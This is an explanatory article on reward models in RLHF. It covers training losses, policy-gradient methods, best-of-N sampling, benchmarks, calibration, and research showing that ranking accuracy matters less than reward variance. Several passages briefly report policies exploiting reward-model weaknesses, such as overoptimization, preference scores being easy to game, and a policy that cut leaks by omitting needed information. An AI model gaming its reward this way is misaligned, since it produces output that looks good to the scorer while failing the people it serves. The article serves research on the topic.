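# What Makes a Good Reward Model in RLHF

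## What is a reward model and what does it do in RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Its central component is the reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to reflect how good the response is. People compare a limited number of responses, the reward model learns to predict those comparisons, and the language model is then trained to produce responses with higher predicted scores. The reward model can score every response in a long training run, which a team of people could not do.

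Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on narrow language tasks such as summarization. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI applied it to general instructions in InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model. Most later pipelines descend from that design. RLHF uses a learned score because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell a better answer from a worse one. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that comparing answers is much easier than writing a good one from scratch.

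### Demonstrations and comparisons

RLHF starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next piece of text. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the SFT data covered some 13,000 prompts. More recently, *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, used 9 million SFT examples, all from public datasets and many generated by other language models.

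From here on, the language model in training is usually called the policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The SFT model is the starting policy. It generates several responses to each new prompt, and a labeler marks which are better. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four contains six preference pairs (two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one), and a ranking of nine contains 36. The team gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Some teams also ask how strongly the labeler prefers one response, but they commonly reduce the answer to a better-or-worse label before training.

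These labels only record which of two responses a labeler preferred, so both responses can be wrong. Labelers also disagree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Lambert reports that pairs work best when they are on-policy, which here means that the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, since every model has its own habits of phrasing and typical mistakes.

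### From comparisons to scores

A standard reward model begins as a copy of a language model, often the SFT model. Engineers replace the layer that outputs next-word probabilities with a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. The model must then learn to produce this number from labels that compare responses without scoring them.

The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. For a prompt x and responses A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B):

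P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano et al., 2026) derives the formula above from an older idea in economics. Suppose a labeler perceives each response's true worth plus some random error, and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly.

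Training then minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the label people actually gave:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0, the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is σ(2.0 − 1.0) = 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the labeler chose A and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if the labeler chose B. The correction to the score difference is about 2.7 times as large when the labeler chose B. Labels that contradict the current scores therefore change them most, while pairs that the model already separates widely in agreement with the label have little effect.

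Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairs that reuse the same nine responses. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team fixed this by keeping every pair from a prompt in the same batch and averaging their losses.

Because the formula contains only the difference between two scores, adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted probability or the loss. Adding 5 to scores of 2.0 and 1.0 gives 7.0 and 6.0, but the difference is still 1.0, the probability is still 0.73 and the loss is still 0.31. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a 7 on one prompt and a 2 on another don't show which answer is better. The data therefore can't single out one correct reward model, and Zeng and colleagues note that the scores become unique only once someone fixes the score of a reference response.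 Teams choose a zero point by convention. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the starting policy's average to zero. Multiplying the scores does change the predicted probability. Doubling the original scores to 4.0 and 2.0 raises it from 0.73 to 0.88.

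### Training the policy against the scores

In the last stage the policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the policy to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is a response that the policy π gives to prompt x, π₀ is the starting policy, and β is a number that the engineers choose.

The first term, the expected reward, shifts probability toward responses with high scores. The second term penalizes the KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the trained policy has moved from the policy it started from. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the responses the policy now gives. A response that has become ten times as likely as at the start contributes log 10, or 2.3 nats, so with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers its score by 0.23.

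The penalty serves several purposes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as protecting abilities the model acquired in pretraining and SFT. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) warns that text becomes less coherent without it. InstructGPT's team added it to counter overoptimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

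This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. For the pair above, with scores one point apart, the odds of A over B grow by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1, so β sets how much a one-point difference counts. Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt again has no effect, because the rescaling cancels it. Computing this solution directly is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible response, so practitioners approximate it by sampling.

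The sampling methods belong to the policy gradient family, which makes sampled responses more or less likely according to their reward. Each compares a response's reward with a baseline, roughly what the policy could expect on that prompt, and the surplus or shortfall decides the direction and size of the push. Three algorithms recur in the research on reward models:

- Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017); it trains an extra network to predict the baseline and removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set ratio, such as 20%, in one update.
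- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to RLHF, drops the extra network and uses the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt as the baseline.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the average of the whole group of responses, divides by the group's standard deviation, and keeps PPO's limit on each update.

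Suppose four responses to one prompt score 2, 1, 1 and 0, and ignore the KL penalty. For the best response, RLOO subtracts the mean of the other three scores to get 2 − 0.67 = 1.33, while GRPO subtracts the mean of all four and divides by their standard deviation to get (2 − 1) / 0.71 = 1.41. If all four scored the same, both methods would compute 0 for every response, and the policy would learn nothing from the reward on that prompt. For this reason, a section below covers reward variance, the spread of scores over a policy's likely responses.

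Labeling and reinforcement learning can alternate, with each round training a new reward model on fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses. This retraining is one kind of correction stage.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, contrasts the standard two-stage pipeline with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers often use a verifiable reward instead of a learned reward model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using verifiable rewards for all of its reinforcement learning because a learned reward model's noise could swamp the training signal. The KL penalty has also become less common in training with verifiable rewards, according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning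 from Human Feedback* (2025).

Learned rewards are still used where no program can check quality. In Rufus-Air, RLHF is the last of eight stages. Chang and colleagues put it there because preference scores on open-ended answers are the easiest reward to game, and the policy spends less time training on them if they come late. The stage raised the model's win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a chat benchmark, from 38.6% to 53.0%. GLM-4.5-Air, the official release built on the same base model, still scored higher, at 60.3%.

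### Best-of-N sampling and other uses

The other main use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which requires no further training of the policy. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This moves computation from training to inference, since each answer requires generating N responses.

Best-of-N also shifts the distribution of answers away from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues calculate the shift as log N − (N − 1)/N nats, which is 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Beyond small N, each additional nat requires nearly three times as many samples, so best-of-N stays close to the starting policy unless N is enormous.

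Reward models also filter training data. A team can sample many responses, keep the highest-scoring ones and fine-tune on those. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a third major application, alongside selection and reinforcement learning.

### The forms a reward model takes

Everything so far has assumed one scalar score per response. That is the most common form and the cheapest to run.

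A reward model can return scores for several attributes, such as accuracy and clarity, instead of a single score. It is then usually trained on ratings rather than comparisons, and the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and given ratings. Someone has to choose how to weight the scores before a policy can train on them, and those weights become part of the reward.

A generative reward model is a language model that writes out a judgment before giving a score or a preference. It can judge one response or compare two. Liu and colleagues find that on some reasoning tasks, generative models beat scalar ones built on the same base model, especially at choosing among candidate answers. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, writes that generative models tend to trail on reward-model benchmarks. Both can be true, because Liu and colleagues hold the base model fixed, while the models on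 a leaderboard may have different base models. Writing out judgments also takes time, which adds up when a training run needs one for every sample.

Reward models also differ in how much of a response each score covers. An outcome reward model judges a solution by whether its final answer is correct, while a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Step scores show where a solution went wrong, but they require labels for every step.

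### Why experiments replace people with a gold reward

Ideally, researchers would test a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people whether the answers improved. Doing this even once is expensive, and most researchers can't afford to do it for dozens of reward models at many points during training, with differences so small that each takes thousands of judgments to detect.

Gao and colleagues replaced human judgment with a strong "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. On those labels they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to serve as proxies, the imperfect copies that a real project would have. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and used the gold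 model to measure how true quality changed, at almost no cost per measurement.

Researchers still use this design at larger scale. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, giving up to 300,000 comparisons.

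Any biases in a gold model count as quality in the experiment. Its labels are also perfectly consistent, whereas InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with each other roughly a quarter of the time. Aouad and colleagues address the consistency problem by also running a version in which labels are drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The bias problem has no comparable fix. Gold-reward results are therefore strong evidence about how a proxy departs from its target, but weaker evidence about what people would think of the resulting text.

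### What a reward model can be good at

A reward model can be good at predicting labels, picking the best of several responses, or training a policy. These are different abilities because each depends on different information in the scores.

A reward model's ranking accuracy is the share of labeled comparisons whose label it predicts correctly. It depends only on which response in each pair scores higher, and benchmarks usually measure it on a fixed set of responses from many models. Best-of-N depends on which of the policy's own responses scores highest. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the score gaps across all the sampled responses, and those responses change as the policy learns. Suppose one reward model scores response A at 2.0 and response B at 1.0, while another scores them at 1.01 and 1.00. Both rank A above B, and best-of-N would choose A with either model. Under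 RLOO without score rescaling, however, the second model gives the policy a learning signal one hundredth the size.

In practice, too, a reward model can have one of these abilities and lack another. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, correlated with worse results after RLHF. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested reward models on that benchmark's successor, in best-of-N sampling, and in PPO. Models that came from a different model family than the policy, or had been trained on a different range of prompts, did well on the first two but lagged in PPO.

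## Does ranking more responses correctly make a reward model better?

Developers usually compare reward models by their ranking accuracy. Higher accuracy generally helps, but how much depends on how the developer uses the scores. Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N sampling well but those of reinforcement learning less well, and two equally accurate reward models can produce policies of quite different quality.

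### How benchmarks measure ranking accuracy

In the simplest kind of benchmark, each prompt x comes with a better response and a worse one. Accuracy counts how often the better response scores higher:

accuracy = (comparisons with r(x, better) > r(x, worse)) / (all comparisons)

Random scores would get 50%.

Accuracy also depends on which responses the benchmark pairs up, so Razin and colleagues define it relative to a particular distribution of response pairs. They warn that a public benchmark can mislead, because during RLHF the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts.

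A reward model's accuracy can depend heavily on how the pairs are chosen. Many early benchmarks took the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognizing the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) instead used GPT-4o to write both the correct and the incorrect response, each in three styles: short, long, and long with Markdown formatting. When the incorrect response had the more elaborate style, even state-of-the-art reward models ranked only 46.6% of pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

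The original RewardBench has 2,985 prompts with two responses each, and it took many of them from existing tests of language models. Its successor, *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts, and about 70% of them are previously unreleased questions from real users. The new prompts matter because a developer may already have tuned a model on the older tests. The benchmark covers six domains:

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right |
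|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the correct answer |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses a request that a model should refuse |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question that the user asked |
| Ties | 102 | It is any one of several correct answers |

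In the first five domains, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones. The reward model gets credit only if it scores the right response highest, so random scoring would be correct 25% of the time. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domains, so the 102 Ties prompts together count as much as the 495 Focus prompts. Models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench. The best model in the paper, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1 but scored only 66.3 on precise instructions.

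The Ties domain also tests the size of the score gaps. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and all of them should outscore every wrong one. The gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers. Suppose red scores 3.0, green 2.0 and brown 1.5. Both correct answers outscore the wrong one, but a policy would gain more reward by switching from green to red (1.0) than from brown to green (0.5). Training on these scores would push the policy toward an arbitrary favorite among the correct answers more strongly than it would push the policy from a wrong answer to a correct one.

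### Accuracy and best-of-N sampling

A perfectly accurate reward model, one that orders every pair of responses to a prompt correctly, is always optimal for best-of-N sampling. It gives the best of the N responses the highest score, so that response is selected regardless of the size of the gaps between scores.

This guarantee requires perfect accuracy on the policy's own responses to users' prompts. If accuracy is even slightly below 100%, it matters which pairs the reward model gets wrong. Take 100 responses to one prompt, which form 4,950 pairs. Suppose a reward model orders 99 of the responses perfectly but ranks the worst one first. Only the 99 pairs containing that response are wrong, so accuracy is 98%, yet best-of-100 returns the worst response. Another reward model that ranks the best response first and orders the rest at random has an accuracy of about 51%, but best-of-100 returns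 the best response every time.

Real reward models are rarely so lopsided, and average accuracy is a good guide in practice. *RewardBench 2* took questions from seven test suites, covering areas such as math, coding, factual recall and instruction following, and generated 16 answers to each with one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each of 113 reward models scored these answers, and only its top-scored answer to each question counted toward its test results. The reward models' benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with these results, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

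The Factuality domain predicted the results best, and Math predicted the math and coding results especially well. Focus and Ties were less predictive, probably because none of the seven suites directly tests those abilities. The overall correlation somewhat overstates the benchmark's usefulness because the 113 reward models ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. A developer choosing between two models near the top would learn less from their scores. The experiment also used only one policy.

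### Accuracy and trained policies

The argument about best-of-N doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Three studies from 2024 measured how much a developer can still learn from accuracy in that setting.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared best-of-N and PPO directly. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each on data with a different share of the labels flipped. Each reward model then took a turn as the gold reward while the other nine served as its proxies, which gave 90 proxy–gold pairs. The policy also started from Llama 3, and the PPO runs had no KL penalty. To measure the outcome, the team used what they call the normalized drop ratio:

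ratio = (J(trained on proxy) − J(start)) / (J(trained on gold) − J(start))

Here J is the average gold score of a policy's responses. If the starting policy averages 1.0, and training raises that to 3.0 with the gold reward and 2.5 with the proxy, the ratio is 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75. Training on the proxy therefore achieved three quarters of the improvement from training on the gold reward. A negative ratio means that training on the proxy made the policy worse.

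Accuracy on RewardBench had a Spearman correlation with this ratio of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree completely. Higher accuracy therefore tended to go with a higher ratio, but proxies with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies. Wen and colleagues attribute the lower PPO figure to the method itself, since best-of-N stays closer to the starting policy and its results are easier to predict.

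They then varied the test set to find out which comparisons are most informative:

- **Rank of the responses.** For best-of-N, accuracy predicted results best when the test paired middling responses with poor ones. For PPO, pairs of very good and middling responses worked better. PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model spends more of the run judging good responses.
- **Source of the responses.** Taking the test responses from the policy itself didn't consistently help. It gave the highest correlation of any single source for PPO (0.65), but one of the lowest for best-of-N (0.64).
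- **Match between prompts.** For best-of-N, accuracy on math prompts predicted results on math prompts (0.61) much better than accuracy on chat prompts did (0.29). For PPO, even math accuracy barely predicted math results (0.15), perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes the policy's behavior on others. Rewording the test prompts also weakened the PPO correlation.
- **Responses per prompt.** Going from two to five responses per prompt raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. With a fixed budget for human comparisons, however, the extra responses brought no significant benefit for PPO.

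The study also suggests why equally accurate reward models can behave so differently. Their errors are evidently not just independent noise, and some probably favor particular kinds of response, which optimization then selects. If each proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, accuracy alone would determine how far to trust the scores. For example, with as much noise as real variation in quality, the proxy would rank 75% of pairs correctly, and each point gained in proxy score would bring half a point of true improvement on average. The best-of-N results included outliers that this calculation doesn't predict. With one gold model, true quality hardly fell as optimization continued, while with another it declined under nearly every proxy, even where accuracy was similar.

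All ten reward models shared one base model and differed only in their flipped labels. Reward models that differ in training data, size and architecture may have more varied errors, so accuracy could predict even less among them.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* used more varied reward models and real human judges. It introduces a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, with 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check and 16,038 human votes between pairs of responses. To validate the benchmark, the team used nine leading reward models to train nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They put these models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

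Accuracy on the human-preference pairs was the best predictor of how users rated the trained models. The benchmark had a correlation of 0.77 with those ratings, and accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 when most of the weight went to each reward model's weakest prompt categories. A policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in one area even if the reward model is accurate on average.

In these same experiments, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results. Both benchmarks measure accuracy, so the difference must come from the comparisons they contain. RewardBench uses curated pairs, some with planted flaws, while the new benchmark uses votes from ordinary users comparing strong models. The users who later judged the trained policies came from the same site, which probably also helped the new benchmark.

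The starting model had an Arena rating of 1178. Five of the nine reward models raised it, the best to 1216. The other four left it between 1172 and 1176, within the margin of error of the starting rating. The 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model led to a rating 31 points higher than the 20-billion-parameter version did, although the larger one was slightly more accurate on the checkable answers (63% against 60%).

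This experiment trained the policies with direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of PPO. Each reward model ranked 16 responses to a prompt, and the team paired the top one with a response from a randomly chosen rank. Only the order of the scores affected the training data, which makes the setup closer to best-of-N than to PPO. It's therefore unsurprising that accuracy predicted policy performance well. The study also covers only one base model, and nine reward models is a small sample for estimating a correlation.

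In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that in every task they tested, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model rather than the most accurate one. They trained reward models for the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers, and saved versions at many points during training. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then used these reward models in PPO on three sizes of T5, an older family of language models.

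This result may not hold in general. Chen and colleagues scored the trained policies with three other reward models, which were only 70% to 78% accurate. These scoring models were hardly better than the best reward models under test, so small differences between policies may reflect scoring errors. The saved versions of the reward models also differed in more than accuracy, because longer training changes the size and spread of the scores too. On two of the three tasks, the most successful reward models gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones, so the spread could explain part of the result. All the experiments used a single dataset with fewer than 4,000 training examples.

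### How low accuracy can go

Developers still can't ignore accuracy. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) found a point at which a reward model does more harm than good. They trained AI agents to write messages on a user's behalf without leaking private information. Their reward models were small language models that compared two candidate messages and wrote out a verdict.

Before any reward-model training, three such models predicted the human verdict 43%, 48% and 52% of the time, and policies trained on their verdicts ended up worse than they started. After training on human annotations, the same models reached 77%, 77% and 83%, and every policy trained on their verdicts improved. The share of messages that neither leaked private information nor left out something the task needed rose by 5 to 7 percentage points.

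The floor's exact position is uncertain. The verdict had three options, including a tie, so the chance level isn't 50%, and Tamber and colleagues don't report how much worse the policies became. The floor also depends on what information the reward model has. When the team gave the untrained models the human annotations for each prompt during scoring, the models' verdicts produced the best policies, with gains of 8 to 15 points.

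The trained reward models also had a flaw that their accuracy didn't reflect. They were trained on leaks and overall preference but not on omissions, because annotators had marked too few. With the most accurate of these models, the policy learned to protect privacy partly by saying less. The share of messages that leaked fell from 56% to 28%, but the share that left out necessary information rose from 53% to 62%.

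Once a reward model's accuracy is well above the minimum needed, improving it further may help little. In the PPO experiment from *RewardBench 2* (covered in a later section), reward models with quite different benchmark scores produced similarly good policies, as long as they suited the policy being trained.

### Calibration

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, not on whether the implied confidence is right. A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often responses win. For example, responses it gives a 70% chance of winning should win about 70% of the time.

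Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured calibration for the reward models on RewardBench 2. They turned the scores of the four responses into probabilities with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. The probability that response i is best is

P(i is best) = e^(r_i) / (sum of e^(r_j) over all four responses)

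Under a softmax, scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give the top response a 53% chance of being the best. Doubling every score raises that chance to 78%. The order stays the same, so accuracy does too, but the two reward models differ greatly in confidence, and at most one of them can be calibrated. To measure calibration error, the team grouped predictions by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with its actual success rate, and averaged the gaps.

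Accurate reward models tended to be well calibrated. This link was strongest in the Focus and Safety domains and weakest in Math and Precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies gradually in Focus and Safety, while in the other two a small mistake can make a whole answer wrong, which gives the model less to base its confidence on.

So far there is little sign that calibration helps a developer pick a reward model for training. In the label-flipping experiments by Wen and colleagues, calibration error correlated only weakly with best-of-N results (0.17) and PPO results (0.06). The weak correlation for best-of-N makes sense because best-of-N ignores the scale of the scores. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, an engineer can offset scores that are uniformly too large by raising β. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of calibration on RLHF to future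 work.

### Comparing scores across prompts

Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure whether scores are comparable across prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss allows all the scores for a prompt to shift by an arbitrary constant, which doesn't matter when comparing responses to the same prompt. It matters when a team pools responses to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones as training data. If two responses to an easy prompt score 7 and 6 and two responses to a hard prompt score 2 and 1, keeping the top half discards both responses to the hard prompt, whether or not they are worse.

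*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. It kept the 30% of responses that each reward model scored highest, and measured the model's quality by the average human rating of those responses.

One experiment compared otherwise identical reward models trained with two different losses. All the models learned how the responses to each prompt differed from one another, but only those trained with one of the losses also learned each prompt's average rating. The models that didn't learn the averages were slightly more accurate at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses they selected had an average rating 0.12 points lower. The result held in all five pairs of training runs and also for a smaller model. Supplying the averages but shuffling them among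 the prompts also made the selected responses worse, so the benefit came from correct information about each prompt.

In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski adjusted the scores without changing accuracy. For each prompt, they generated a separate set of reference responses and subtracted their average score from every candidate's score, which can't reorder the responses to a prompt. The average rating of the selected responses still fell for all six open reward models in the main test, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points, and for two commercial models that served as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Before the adjustment, the six reward models had selected responses with average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection, so the largest loss removed most of the benefit of using a reward model.

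Three of the six reward models were trained only on preference pairs, yet their scores helped identify which prompts had better answers. For all six, most of the possible remaining improvement would have come from better choices about how many responses to keep from each prompt, which could have added 0.36 to 0.48 points. Ranking the responses within each prompt perfectly would have added at most another 0.06.

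It isn't yet clear that better selection leads to better policies. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some language models on data selected with the original scores and others on data selected with the adjusted scores, and found no difference between the two groups of models.

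## Why does it matter how far apart the scores are?

Policy gradient methods scale each response's update by how far its score lies from the average for its prompt. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to write, the policy learns slowly, even if the reward model ranks every response correctly.

### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues measure this spread with reward variance. For a policy π and a prompt x, it is

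V = E[(r(x, y) − m)²]

where y is a response drawn from π and m is the average score of such responses. V also equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently drawn responses.

Suppose a policy gives responses A and B with equal probability, and a reward model scores them 1 and 0. The variance of the scores is 0.25. If the scores were 0.1 and 0, ranking accuracy would still be perfect, but the variance would be only 0.0025. The variance also depends on the policy. If the policy gave A only 1% of the time, scores of 1 and 0 would have a variance of 0.0099. The same reward model can therefore suit one policy and be nearly useless for another, as a later section discusses.

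Reward variance is easy to confuse with the variance of gradient estimates, a more common topic in reinforcement learning. Each training step estimates the ideal update from a few sampled responses, so the estimate varies with the sample. Engineers try to reduce this noise, for instance by subtracting a baseline from the scores. Subtracting the same baseline from every score for a prompt does not change the reward variance.

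### A case with two responses

The simplest policy to analyze is a tabular one, which has a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each response to each prompt. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. At the start of training, when the KL penalty has no effect yet, the gradient on a response's logit is

π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − m)

Two reward models can both rank a pair of responses correctly but train the policy at different speeds. If the policy gives each response probability 0.5 and the first model scores them 1.0 apart, the better response scores 0.5 above the average, so the gradient on its logit is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the second model scores them 0.1 apart, the gradient is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. With the same learning rate and no KL penalty, training with the second model takes about ten times as many steps to raise the better response to any given probability.

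### A lower bound on training time

Theorem 1 of Razin and colleagues extends this to full language models, which write one token at a time and share their parameters across prompts. The time t needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a fixed amount satisfies

t ≥ C / V^(1/3)

V is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the desired gain, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum response length, and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The bound applies whether the gain is in the reward model's score or in true quality. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long.

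The cube root comes from dividing the responses into two groups. Responses that score within some distance c of the average contribute at most an amount proportional to c to the gradient. Responses further away can contribute more, but by Chebyshev's inequality their total probability is at most V/c². Choosing c to balance these two limits shows that the gradient is at most a constant times V^(1/3). For tabular policies, a tighter argument replaces the cube root with a square root. In the two-response case, the smaller gap reduces the variance 100-fold, so the square-root bound on training time rises tenfold, which matches the direct calculation, while the cube-root bound rises only 4.6-fold.

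A small initial gradient slows training because it also grows slowly at first. The variance can rise only if the policy shifts probability between responses, and the gradient drives that shift. Razin and colleagues show that the variance, V, grows no faster than a constant times V^(4/3), so the limit on its growth is tightest when V is lowest. Suppose one response scores 1, all the others score 0, and the policy gives the good one once in 10,000 attempts. The variance is about 0.0001, and so is the gradient on the good response's logit. That tiny gradient has to make the response more common before it can grow.

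Theorem 1 limits how fast training can go, but it doesn't guarantee that high variance makes training fast. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on models that reason about text and images, proves a partial converse for REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method. The expected improvement in the training reward is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

### Perfect accuracy with slow training

Accuracy doesn't constrain the size of the gaps between scores, so it doesn't constrain training speed either. Theorem 2 shows that, for any starting tabular policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to produce a given gain in true quality, and a very inaccurate one that produces the same gain quickly.

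The proof constructs both models. To slow training by a factor of T, it gives the accurate model scores that are in the correct order but all lie within a band narrower than 1/T. Their variance is then at most 1/T², so by the square-root bound, training time is at least proportional to T. The inaccurate model's scores are 1 for one good response and near 0 for all the others, which are in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy over all pairs is at most 0.2%. Yet if the KL penalty isn't too strong, training with it takes time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the good response's starting probability.

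The inaccurate model succeeds because it gets the one necessary fact right, and its mistakes concern responses that the policy is becoming less likely to produce anyway. The theorem doesn't imply that inaccurate models are better. A fuller version covers almost any pair of accuracy levels, so at nearly every level some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. Experiments are needed to determine whether real reward models differ enough in variance for this to matter.

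### The Pythia-2.8B experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, after SFT on the AlpacaFarm dataset. The gold reward was ArmoRM, a public reward model. They used about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, to train reward models and another 8,300 for reinforcement learning.

The experiment used five reward models trained from the SFT model with the Bradley–Terry loss. They differed only in how many of the prompts had preference pairs from the starting policy, which ranged from 100% down to 0%. The remaining prompts kept their original UltraFeedback responses, and ArmoRM labeled all the pairs. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM itself with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This preserves every ranking but leaves almost no gap between scores on those prompts.

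To compare the models on one scale, the team sampled 10 responses to each of 500 prompts and divided each model's scores by their standard deviation across all 5,000 responses. Each model's scores then have a total variance of 1, so its average reward variance is roughly the share of that total that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which the policy can't learn from.

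| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

About a quarter of the gold reward's spread comes from differences between responses to the same prompt, a smaller share than for any of the five trained models. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on these differences, which may be why they account for more of the spread in the trained models.

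The team then trained the policy with RLOO against each reward model, three times each, using two responses per prompt. The perfectly accurate, low-variance model raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy could even raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. The Pearson correlations after one epoch were:

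| Property of the reward model | Gain in the reward used for training | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.93 | −0.51 |
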